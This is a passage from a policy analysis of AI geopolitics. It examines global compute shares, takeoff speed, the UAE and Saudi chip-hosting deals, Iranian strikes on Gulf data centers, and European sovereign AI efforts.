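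Even so, 18% would be enough to supply two companies like OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI if a single owner held it. Epoch AI guesses that these three together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, an average of at most about 8% of the world total each. But the 18% is scattered over dozens of countries, and many of the chips belong to American companies or are used by them. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

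Talent is harder to count. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in one. A Canadian who has spent twenty years at Google in California counts toward the 87, so the figure includes researchers these countries might lure home as well as those already working there.

The more serious objection is that the United States and China have compute only because other countries help them make it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers with 137 elements, from raw materials to finished models, and traces them through 47 countries and territories. A count of chips in data centers measures only the end of that chain. China looks particularly dependent on the earlier layers, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as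 exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

But a place in the supply chain does not give a government control over it. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain that Liu and Turobov describe, but only one position is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four on its territory. Swiss companies' factories may therefore be subject to other countries' laws, while factories in Vietnam may have foreign owners. It is roughly true that only two states have the compute, but whether other states could withhold its inputs is a separate question, and the answer differs for each input.

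### A takeoff of months and a takeoff of years

The argument that nobody can respond in time depends on the length of the takeoff, the period between AI that can do most AI research and superintelligence. In an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal writes that "middle AI powers will never be able to catch up" if frontier models continue to need colossal amounts of energy, compute and capital and if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves. His conclusion depends on both conditions. If self-improvement needed little hardware, it would help anyone who obtained a good model, and if models were expensive but did not improve themselves, followers would stay a fixed distance behind.

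Suppose the takeoff lasts nine months, as it does in *AI 2027*, and a government decides on the first day to build an AI data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and two to three years in most of the other countries they studied. Even a data center in the Emirates would open more than a year after superintelligence arrived. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 40% of the compute at the end of the nine months would already have been running at the start, and companies would already have ordered most of the rest. Countries would therefore have to rely on roughly the resources they had when the takeoff began.

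If the takeoff instead takes five years, the stock of chips would multiply almost 400 times at the same growth rate, and the chips running on the first day would make up about a quarter of 1% of the final total. Growth may well slow down. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that pace, the original chips would still be only 1% of the total after five years. Today's shares would then matter much less than decisions about where to put new chips. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes large sites in Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India, with expected dates between 2027 and 2031. Most of these would still be under construction at the end of a nine-month takeoff that began in 2027, but most would be open by the end of a five-year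 one if their builders kept to schedule.

Extra time does not guarantee outsiders a bigger share, because the leaders use it too. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe at about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031 and all other countries outside the United States and China at 11%. Their combined 16% is slightly less than their current share in the customs data. If this is right, a slow takeoff would give outsiders a chance to catch up, but they would mostly fail to take it.

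A fast takeoff still leaves some outside players, since stopping something is quicker than building it. A host government could cut the power to a data center in a day, and a nuclear state could threaten one in an afternoon. A ban on exports of chipmaking machines works much more slowly, because chip factories would keep using the machines they have and data centers the chips they have. Such a ban might hardly matter over nine months, but over five years it could determine how much compute either superpower has. The speed of takeoff therefore affects which third countries are players at least as much as how many there are.

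This also limits Segal's point. A country that can never catch up will not lead, but it may still affect when AGI arrives or how the race ends.

### Whether other states follow

Whether a third country has to follow a superpower depends on what the superpower wants. Leicht describes several possible meanings of "winning". If the goal is military superiority, Washington and Beijing will keep their best models and chips for a trusted circle, and everyone else must "pick a patron". If the goal is economic dominance, they will want to sell as much AI as possible, and a country with money or something useful to trade can buy from both. A superpower might also pursue both goals, attaching conditions to its exports that shut its rival out of the customer's market.

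So whether countries are forced to take sides depends on which strategy the superpowers choose. Leicht wrote in AI Frontiers in July 2025 that neither had settled on one. The American order that briefly cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026 looks like a move toward the military strategy.

Leicht thinks that middle powers have little leverage, because all their plans depend on compute, model weights and access to advanced systems, and they control none of these. Abecassis and colleagues describe the same problem as a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese AI risks data theft, worse terms or losing access, while one that holds back falls behind economically and militarily. Countries also have a commercial reason to take sides, since one that wants American customers for its data centers has to look reliable to Americans.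 Compute costs about the same to produce in most places, so Lokshin concludes that trust, stable rules and political alignment with the buyer decide who can export it.

Leicht himself provides the best reply to all this. In *The Awareness Gap* he warns that other advanced economies "might not play their part" in a two-power order, because their governments underestimate how fast AI is improving. A government that fails to secure chips and access in time might turn to China for AI infrastructure on ruinous terms. It would still be a follower, but if enough of America's allies switched sides, they could affect who leads. Other governments might decide that their best hope was to slow AI down. They could withhold chipmaking machines, pass rules that cut into AI companies' revenue or, in desperation, sabotage data centers. Leicht also fears that some economies will collapse because they lose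 jobs to AI without getting enough of its benefits to pay for welfare.

Distinguishing finished AI from its inputs reconciles this with his claim that middle powers control nothing they need. A country can be unable to get AI for itself but still able to delay it for everyone else. That combination is probably the most dangerous, because such a country has little to lose.

As evidence that governments are not paying attention, Leicht cites their response to the Biden administration's diffusion framework, a rule that sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on imports of advanced chips. The framework put India in the second tier. It also divided the European Union between tiers, which threatened any joint project that needed chips. Leicht saw no meaningful public reaction. In the short run, this passivity supports the two-player picture, since governments that don't notice a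 rule are unlikely to resist it. But it is a poor guide to what they would do once AI was visibly eliminating jobs or weakening their security. Mark Carney's speech in January 2026 suggests that some governments have since started paying attention, although Leicht prefers to judge them by what they build.

Leicht found one exception, the United Arab Emirates. Its government saw that it had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them, and it negotiated an export deal that the framework would not have allowed. By his account, that deal was the Trump administration's immediate reason for scrapping the framework. By siding with the United States and buying American chips, the Emirates changed American export policy toward everyone else.

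## Compute hosted abroad: the UAE and Saudi agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have each announced plans for at least 5 gigawatts of data centers using American AI chips. That is close to the 6 GW that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain in 2026. American companies would use much of this capacity, so it is hard to say whose compute it would be.

### Five kinds of control

A company can own the chips in a data center without owning the building or the electricity supply. Another company may run the machines, installing the software and deciding who can log in. The customers who use the output may have no part in any of this, and governments have legal power over everyone involved. Each kind of control gives its holder different powers. An operator can copy a model but can't stop the landlord from shutting the data center down, which can take only minutes. The landlord, however, may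 have no way to read what is on the machines.

The table applies this to two sets of data centers in the Emirates. G42 is the Emirati national AI company, and Khazna, a G42 company, builds its data centers. Stargate UAE is the one-gigawatt cluster planned for OpenAI.

| Kind of control | What it allows | Stargate UAE | Microsoft's UAE data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the chips | Moving, selling or renting them out | Unclear; G42 has a licence to buy some | Microsoft |
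| Owning the site and power | Shutting the machines down | G42, through Khazna | Khazna, at three sites built for Microsoft |
| Running the machines | Choosing the software and who gets access | OpenAI and Oracle | Microsoft |
| Using the output | Research, products, public services | American companies, Emirati government and business | Microsoft's customers, including Emirati public bodies |
| Legal power | Licensing exports, seizing the site | Washington over exports, Abu Dhabi over the site | Washington over exports, Abu Dhabi over the site |

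Legal control over the chips shifts from the US government toward the Emirati government once they are delivered. The US can refuse to license the next shipment, but it cannot easily take back chips that are already in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government can seize those chips, but it can't make more of them or force Nvidia to repair them. A host that wants newer chips every year or two therefore still has a reason to comply with US terms.

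American law can require Microsoft to hand over data it stores abroad. But according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a January 2025 study by four researchers who had visited the country, G42 encrypts data on its Microsoft-based cloud so that a foreign government could obtain it but not read it.

Gulf companies can also host their compute in the United States. The Emirati company G42 was the largest customer of the American chip startup Cerebras and ran one of its clusters in California, where American police could have seized it.

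### How G42 changed sides

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and a brother of the president. American security officials used to regard the company as a security risk because of its ties to China. According to CSIS, they complained that it had invested in firms tied to the Chinese military and intelligence services, and that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had similar ties. G42 also reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, a state-controlled company involved in hacking and surveillance of journalists and dissidents.

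In late 2023 G42 set out to win American trust. It sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, and by its own account scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion. One G42 representative admitted that a good part of this equipment had already lost much of its value. Visiting Microsoft staff saw workers removing Huawei machines.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The deal reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's chips or services for surveillance, and G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on cybersecurity, export controls and customer checks, which Microsoft says they wrote in close consultation with the U.S. and Emirati governments. Late that year, the United States reportedly licensed Nvidia H100 chips for a Microsoft-operated data center in the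 Emirates.

The CSIS researchers doubted that G42 had cut ties with China as completely as it claimed. G42's Chinese investments had reportedly moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. The state telecom company e&, which owned 40% of Khazna as of 2021, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that covered data centers. China usually retaliates when a country removes Chinese equipment, but this time it made no public complaint, and the researchers wondered whether the two governments had a quiet understanding.

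The Biden administration issued its diffusion framework in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May that it was scrapping the framework, just before the main requirements were due to take effect. This left each country to negotiate its own deal with Washington.

The UAE reached its agreement the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with G42 leading a group of American partners and work starting on the first gigawatt (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). In return for Nvidia chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026), a sympathetic report for the New Lines Institute in Washington,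 describes a preliminary agreement to export about 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, possibly until 2030.

A week after the announcement, the partners named the first gigawatt Stargate UAE, after Stargate, the American data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Nellis reported for Reuters that the partners were G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*.

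### The licences

Even after two presidents reach an agreement, the Commerce Department still has to license the chip exports. Microsoft got its licence in September 2025 for the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100s, on top of the 21,500 A100 equivalents it had already installed. The A100 dates from 2020. A GB300, Nvidia's best chip at the time of the licence, is roughly eight times as fast by published arithmetic speeds, so the new licence covered the equivalent of about 7,500 GB300s.

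G42 had to wait until November 19, 2025, for U.S. approval to buy the chips (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and the Saudi company Humain may each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department's export control bureau monitors their compliance.

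The statement does not include the requirements. Officials or others familiar with the approvals declined to describe them to Hawkins for the Bloomberg story *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, so outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions would stop a determined thief.

The licence covered the newest chips on sale, and in that respect it was more generous than G42 might have expected. A G42 executive had told the CSIS researchers that the United States could reasonably wait about six months before exporting its newest chips.

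G42's licence covers only 7% of one year's supply under the preliminary agreement. The first 200 megawatts (MW) of Stargate UAE needs about 100,000 GB300s, and the licence would cover only a third of them. The rest would need further licences, either for G42 or for the American partners.

The partners promised the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE for 2026. After Washington approved the chip exports, UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* reported that it was on course for the third quarter. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that it was still expected before the end of the year. Three weeks later, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described the 200 MW as "supposed to be live this year". The chips that American companies are known to be running in the Emirates are mostly older and belong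 to Microsoft.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia set up Humain in May 2025, around the time of President Trump's visit to the Gulf. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns the company, and the state oil company Aramco has a 49% stake, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The state therefore controls Humain whichever shareholder is in charge.

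When the American licence came through in November 2025, the Saudi company Humain announced partnerships with Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco and xAI. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42* reports that Humain said its projects would use about 600,000 Nvidia chips. That is 17 times the number of GB300s its licence allows. The article also reports that xAI was to be the first customer of a data center of roughly 500 MW, and that AMD's chips could need up to another gigawatt by 2030.

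The projects that followed have been much smaller. Some AMD chips were serving customers by September 2026, with up to 250 MW more planned from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). In October, Humain announced another expansion with Nvidia, of 84 MW. An unnamed American customer will get 50 MW of that, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The same month, Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100 MW data center in Riyadh, a contract that MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates at $1 billion.

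Humain's loans are perhaps the best guide to its near-term plans. In November 2026 it signed two with a Saudi state infrastructure fund, worth up to $667 million together (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies, about $293 million is for chips that will use roughly 25 MW, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve a gigawatt. Humain is building grid connections for 40 times as much computing equipment as the chip loan covers. That makes sense if it expects the chips to come later, since power lines take a long time to build and chips lose value quickly.

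Humain says it is on schedule to build more than 6 GW of data center capacity, and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion for one gigawatt. At that price, 6 GW would cost $180 billion, and $2.5 billion would pay for about 83 MW. Saudi Arabia has also been limiting its spending, and Hancock (2026) warns in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that Humain may struggle to attract customers.

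### What a gigawatt holds

Companies announce data centers in gigawatts and governments license chips by the thousand, so comparing the two requires converting power into chips. The market research firm TrendForce estimates that a GB300 system with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a gigawatt would power about 514,000 chips.

This assumes that the whole gigawatt goes to computing equipment. If it also has to cover cooling and other overheads, which IT Business Net says add 18% in modern Emirati designs, the number of chips falls to about 436,000. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives about 27,000 chips for Humain's 84 MW expansion, or 3.1 kilowatts each, so a gigawatt would hold only about 320,000. Some of Humain's chips will be from Nvidia's next generation, which probably need more power per chip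 and do more work with it.

Half a million GB300s would therefore fill about one gigawatt of data center capacity. Exporting that many each year for five years, from 2025 to 2030, would be just enough to fill the 5 GW campus, which suggests that the negotiators had roughly this plan in mind.

If a GB300 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, based on published speeds, one gigawatt of GB300s would equal about 1.3 million H100s, and the full campus about 6.4 million. That is well above Epoch AI's estimate of the combined compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. But the campus will take years to build, and by then those companies should have many times more.

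The comparison with *AI 2027* has the same problem. OpenBrain has 6 GW in 2026, when Stargate UAE will have at most 0.2 GW. The campus would draw nearly as much as OpenBrain, 5.9 GW with overheads, only once it had 5 GW of computing equipment.

The next table shows separately what companies have announced, what they have permission for, and what they have built. It includes only licences that the Commerce Department or the companies have made public.

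| | Announced | Licensed | Installed | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and partners, UAE | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | 35,000 GB300 equivalents (about 70 MW) | No published chip count; first 200 MW under construction | None confirmed by mid-November 2026 |
| Microsoft, UAE | 160 MW at three sites | At least 81,900 A100 equivalents | 21,500 A100 equivalents by November 2025 | Those 21,500, serving customers |
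| Humain, Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW | 35,000 GB300 equivalents (about 70 MW) | No published total | Some AMD chips; size not published |

The known licences for G42 and Humain cover little more than 1% of what the two companies have announced. The 1% is not a forecast, because American partners may have their own licences for Stargate UAE and licences tend to come in stages. Still, it is a mistake to put 5 GW in Abu Dhabi in a scenario set in 2027, since that figure is the announced total.

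### Gulf money in American AI

The Emirates also pay for data centers in the United States, mainly through MGX, an investment company headed by Sheikh Tahnoun. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and G42 founded MGX in March 2024, and its backers expect it to reach $100 billion in assets, according to CSIS. MGX invested in both OpenAI and xAI in their 2024 funding rounds and was one of the four initial equity investors in the American Stargate, which plans to spend $500 billion. It is also a partner in a fund with Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock that started with $30 billion of equity, most of it for infrastructure in the United States.

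MGX planned to put about $7 billion into Stargate, according to Hussain. That is 1.4% of the venture's total and about 1% of what five American companies will spend on capital projects this year, so losing it would have little effect on Amazon or Google.

OpenAI might notice, because it depends much more on outside investors. In November 2026 it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government use of AI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Gulf funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a $20–30 billion financing round.

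MGX's minority stake does not let it tell OpenAI what to do. But the small group around Sheikh Tahnoun, who also runs the host country's national security, is both OpenAI's investor and its landlord. Together, these roles give the group more influence than any one of them would alone. OpenAI has influence in return, since a government with billions invested in the company would lose money by harming it.

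### The war reaches the data centers

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In early March, Iranian drones "directly struck" two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the American military.

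AWS divides its Emirati operation into three zones so that a failure in one leaves the others working. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that in September, six months after the strikes, AWS announced it could not restore data held only in one of them. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

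These were general cloud sites, and there is no evidence that a frontier developer lost a training run. But a large AI cluster would be at least as fragile, because its expensive machines, cooling and power equipment sit close together. In April the Iranian military threatened Stargate UAE in a video that it said showed the site's location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war.

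The Emirati government is quietly changing its plans, according to six people who spoke anonymously to Reuters for the story in The Straits Times. The first phase will go ahead with extra protection. The rest will probably become a network of data centers around the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometer campus. Officials are considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Reuters could not find out what this would cost or how long it would take. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

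Spreading out the sites makes them harder to destroy but also less useful for training one enormous model, which is easiest when all the chips are close together. Distance matters less for running finished models, and G42 executives told the CSIS researchers that most of the 5 GW they hoped to build in the country would be used for that. This compute still matters in an AGI race because, in an intelligence explosion, finished models running in huge numbers do the AI research, and a developer short of chips could run some of them in Abu Dhabi.

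Using only drones, Iran has so far affected American compute in the Gulf more than either host government has, although it does not own, host, operate, use or license any of these machines. *AI 2027* treats sabotage as something that great powers consider late in the race, but Iran, a regional power, carried it out in 2026 while under heavy bombardment and when AGI did not appear close.

*Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published in the Quincy Institute's online magazine Responsible Statecraft, argues that the United States made these data centers targets by turning investment in them into a test of loyalty and then using them for its military. The institute favors American military restraint. If the article is right, a Gulf government can't protect the sites just by staying out of a war, because their American ties make them targets.

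### Power, capital and Chinese suppliers

Supporters of the Gulf deals point first to electricity. American developers struggle to connect new data centers to the grid, while the Emirates have money, gas, sun and four new nuclear reactors. CSIS cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that the country will have 5.4 GW more generating capacity than it needs in 2030. Executives at most of the leading American cloud and AI companies said the Emirates would be at least as attractive as the United States for building at this scale, as long as export licences kept coming quickly.

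With overheads, the 5 GW campus could draw 5.9 GW at full load, more than the UAE's entire forecast power surplus. IT Business Net calculates that it would use about 52 terawatt-hours a year, or 30% of all the electricity the country used in 2025. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts it at a quarter of current demand. Abu Dhabi would have to build power stations for the campus, which it may well do faster than most American states could.

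Whether the deals add compute depends mainly on whether American developers are short of power or chips. If chip production is the limit, as CNAS argues, a chip installed in Abu Dhabi is unavailable for use in Texas, and the deals move compute abroad without increasing the total. They increase it only if finished chips would otherwise sit unused for lack of electricity. Power could become the limit within a year or two, and Humain seems to be borrowing in the expectation that it will.

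The evidence that the Gulf builds data centers faster and more cheaply is mixed. Khazna promised Microsoft a 100 MW data center in 15 to 18 months for $272 million, or $2.7 million per megawatt. That figure probably leaves out some costs, because Khazna's chief executive gave an average of $8–12 million per megawatt for a group of new sites, about the same as the American average of $10–11 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that building in the Emirates saves only about two months, and Stargate UAE had still not opened 18 months after it was announced.

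The argument from capital is stronger. The UAE has invested in American AI, partly in exchange for chips. It is less certain that the United States needed the money, given how much its own companies spend.

Microsoft executives told the CSIS researchers that Chinese companies would have built the Emirates' AI infrastructure if Microsoft had stayed away. American pressure did get Huawei's machines out of G42's data centers, but China was never a very strong alternative, because it cannot make enough good AI chips for itself. It could still supply models, telecom equipment and a modest number of chips, and the Emirates have kept buying from it outside AI. Emirati officials repeatedly said they had chosen the United States because its technology was better, which is a good reason to expect them to stay for now, but not if China catches up.

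### Diversion, theft and the rulers

Critics worry first that China will end up using the chips. They could be smuggled, though this should be harder with GB300s, which come in large cabinets of 72 chips, than with boxes of single chips, and the licences require regular reports. A Chinese company could also rent the machines through an intermediary, which would be harder to detect because inspectors would still find every chip in place. G42 told the CSIS researchers that it checks its customers and takes particular care with those who train frontier models. Such checks only work if the company wants them to, and G42 also complained that compliance costs were driving customers to less strict competitors.

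Hussain, who supports the deals, proposes tracking devices in the chips and a report from the Emirates on every shipment. Trackers would reveal that a server rack had been stolen, but they can't show who is logged in to it. To know that, American officials would need an operator they trust, which is a good argument for having Microsoft or OpenAI run the machines.

Models could also be stolen, even from a data center with an American operator. A computer has to hold a model's weights to run it. Microsoft reports that it uses its chips in the Emirates to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the weights of some American models are presumably in the country already. The CSIS researchers toured a G42 data center and found no reason to doubt that its security met normal American commercial standards, but they doubted that such standards, in either country, would stop a foreign intelligence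 service as models became more valuable.

Hosting a model abroad makes it somewhat easier to steal, since the host government can order a data center's guards to open the doors. Models kept at home can be stolen too, and in *AI 2027* Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model from American soil. The sensible precaution is to keep the most dangerous models at home and run only released ones abroad, where a thief would gain a product that anyone can already pay to use. In an intelligence explosion, though, a developer would be tempted to use all its chips for research, including those in Abu Dhabi, which would mean sending its best model there.

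The last worry is that no Emirati voter or court is likely to stop Sheikh Tahnoun if he decides to use a data center for surveillance or as a threat. G42's contract with Microsoft forbids surveillance, and G42 would lose its supply of chips if it were caught breaking the terms. Whether that would deter him depends on how much he still wants from the United States.

According to the CSIS study, a foreign official told two CSIS researchers that several Emirati leaders are "true believers" in AGI and that Sheikh Tahnoun expects AI to do any human job in the near future. This account is secondhand, and Sheikh Tahnoun has made no public statement about it. If it is true, the Emirates differ from the governments that Leicht accuses of not paying attention, and their leaders will know how valuable the chips they host are before the race reaches its most dangerous months.

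For now, there would be little to seize. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would equal about 260,000 H100s, perhaps a fifth of what a company like OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and a much smaller share of what it has today. Losing it would hurt OpenAI without putting it out of the race. Losing a finished campus would be more serious, especially if OpenAI had come to rely on it for research.

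## Sovereign AI in Europe, Japan, South Korea and India

The Gulf states are trying to get a share of American AI by hosting it. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and India also buy American technology, but their governments want some AI that they can use without another state's permission. "Sovereign AI" is the usual name for this effort, which includes everything from cloud contracts to plans to train one of the world's best models.

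### What a state can control

The most modest aim of sovereign AI is control over data and law. The data stays in the country and domestic courts decide who may see it, but the technology can be entirely foreign. SoftBank, the Japanese telecom and investment group, runs its sovereign cloud on software from the American company Oracle (SoftBank, 2026). A Japanese hospital could keep its records in Japan this way, but the service would soon run into problems if Washington ordered Oracle to stop supporting the software.

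A state gets more from controlling data centers. If domestic companies own the site and the machines, they can run any model whose weights they have, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. A South Korean ministry could run a Chinese open-weight model on Korean machines for years, since nobody can recall a downloaded file. But it would have no say over the next version and might never get one.

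The most ambitious aim is the ability to train a frontier model at home, which takes leading researchers and far more compute. A country can have some of this ability without controlling the hardware. The French company Mistral AI trains its own models, but Brookings describes its growing reliance on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

Brookings considers independence at every level infeasible and recommends "modular sovereignty", in which a country keeps control where it matters most and accepts dependence elsewhere. The advice is sensible, but it leaves each government to decide what matters most, and the four programs differ widely on that.

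Europe, Japan, South Korea and India differ much less in their choice of chips. South Korea's big purchase is from Nvidia, which also supplies the chips for Japan's national model. After a trade deal with the United States, the European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for its planned data centers, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. India's shared pool also consists almost entirely of American-designed chips.

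As in Abu Dhabi, Washington controls the next shipment of chips but not those already delivered. A country that wants domestic AI only as a fallback could keep old chips running for several years, while one competing at the frontier constantly needs new ones. American control over chips is therefore close to a veto on joining the race, but it is a much weaker threat to countries that only want a fallback.

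### How far behind the models are

In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) put Europe's models 6–12 months behind the leading models and China's 3–6 months behind, measured by how long ago the leading models first performed as well. Mistral's best model at the time scored 75.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, against 85.1% for the Chinese DeepSeek V3.1 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Mistral's model also cost more to use than DeepSeek's.

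In August 2026, South Korea's science ministry published results on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Motif 3, from the startup Motif Technologies, scored 47. The ministry ranked it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026). If the ministry is right, the best models from Europe, Japan and India all scored below 47. The other Korean models in the government's contest also scored lower, with Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG AI Research at 31 (Lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026).

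Scores don't convert directly into months, but the ministry's goals give a rough lower limit on the lag. The ministry wants its national models to get closer to the open-weight models used worldwide, and it wants a separate, larger project to compete with the leading Chinese models. Korean models must therefore trail Chinese models, which trail American ones. Even Motif seems likely to lag by more than six months.

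A model from last year may be good enough for everyday use, but in an intelligence explosion it would become outdated much faster. At a progress multiplier of 3, the leader would do three years' worth of ordinary research in the twelve months a follower needed to reach the leader's old position.

### Europe

The European Union buys its public computing power through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking with the participating countries. EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers and supports 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and small companies access to machines and advice. It puts the investment in the AI factories at €2.6 billion across 16 countries. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were near the top of Epoch AI's estimated range at the end of 2025, they each had on average more than 50 times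 as much computing power as JUPITER.

The next step is up to seven "AI gigafactories". Four medium-sized sites would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three large ones at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, the seven would have at least 600,000 chips. If these were Nvidia GB300s, they would equal 1.5 million H100s, slightly more than the average for those three American companies at the end of 2025.

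But the gigafactories will not open before 2028. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to start work within 18 months. Even at the slower of Epoch AI's two growth rates, the world's stock of AI compute would be about ten times its end-2025 size by mid-2028, so 1.5 million H100s would be about 1% of it. Newer chips could make that share several times larger, but it would still be small for an economy of Europe's size.

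The deadline for bids was originally November 12, 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives December 3 for one group of bids and February 4, 2027 for the other, because some member states had not finished their budget procedures.

Most of the money is also uncertain. The headline figure is €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public. Brookings notes that in February 2025 the EU originally aimed for €20 billion. Open Future counts only about €1 billion of firm EU money, which member states are expected to match. The rest depends on an EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed on. The public money is a promise to buy computing time, so companies have to raise most of the construction costs.

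Negele and colleagues explain why private investors have not filled the gap. In the first half of 2024, EU start-ups got about 6% of the world's AI start-up funding. Mistral expected $60 million of revenue in 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was already running at $10 billion a year. A developer that far behind can't easily pay for the next, more expensive model. But in September 2025, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral.

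Talent is a similar problem. Europe trains many AI researchers, but in 2022 only about 8% of the world's top ones worked in continental Europe and another 8% in Britain, while a majority worked in the United States. Those who stay are spread over many small centers. Negele and colleagues also stress the price of electricity, which for industry was 158% higher in the EU than in the United States in 2023. This probably matters less than it seems, because Lokshin found that chips make up most of the cost of compute. Getting a new data center approved takes 48 months on average, which is a more serious obstacle if AGI is a few years away.

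The most original finding in Negele and colleagues' report is that Britain and the EU differ greatly in how well they could tell how close AGI is. Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million and hired leading researchers within three months. The institute and its parent department have at least 300 people working on AI policy and tracking AI progress. The EU AI Office has more legal power over developers and covers a much larger territory, but it started with €46 million and has no mandate for defense or national security. France has a consortium of existing institutes, and Germany has no equivalent body.

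This weakness is also the cheapest to fix. Negele and colleagues attribute it mainly to a lack of political will and recommend that the Commission's president order a report on preparing for AGI. A gigafactory takes years to build, but a few dozen good analysts could warn European leaders in time to use whatever bargaining power they have. Access has its limits, though. In *AI 2027*, the British institute does not know about OpenBrain's internal models.

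### Japan

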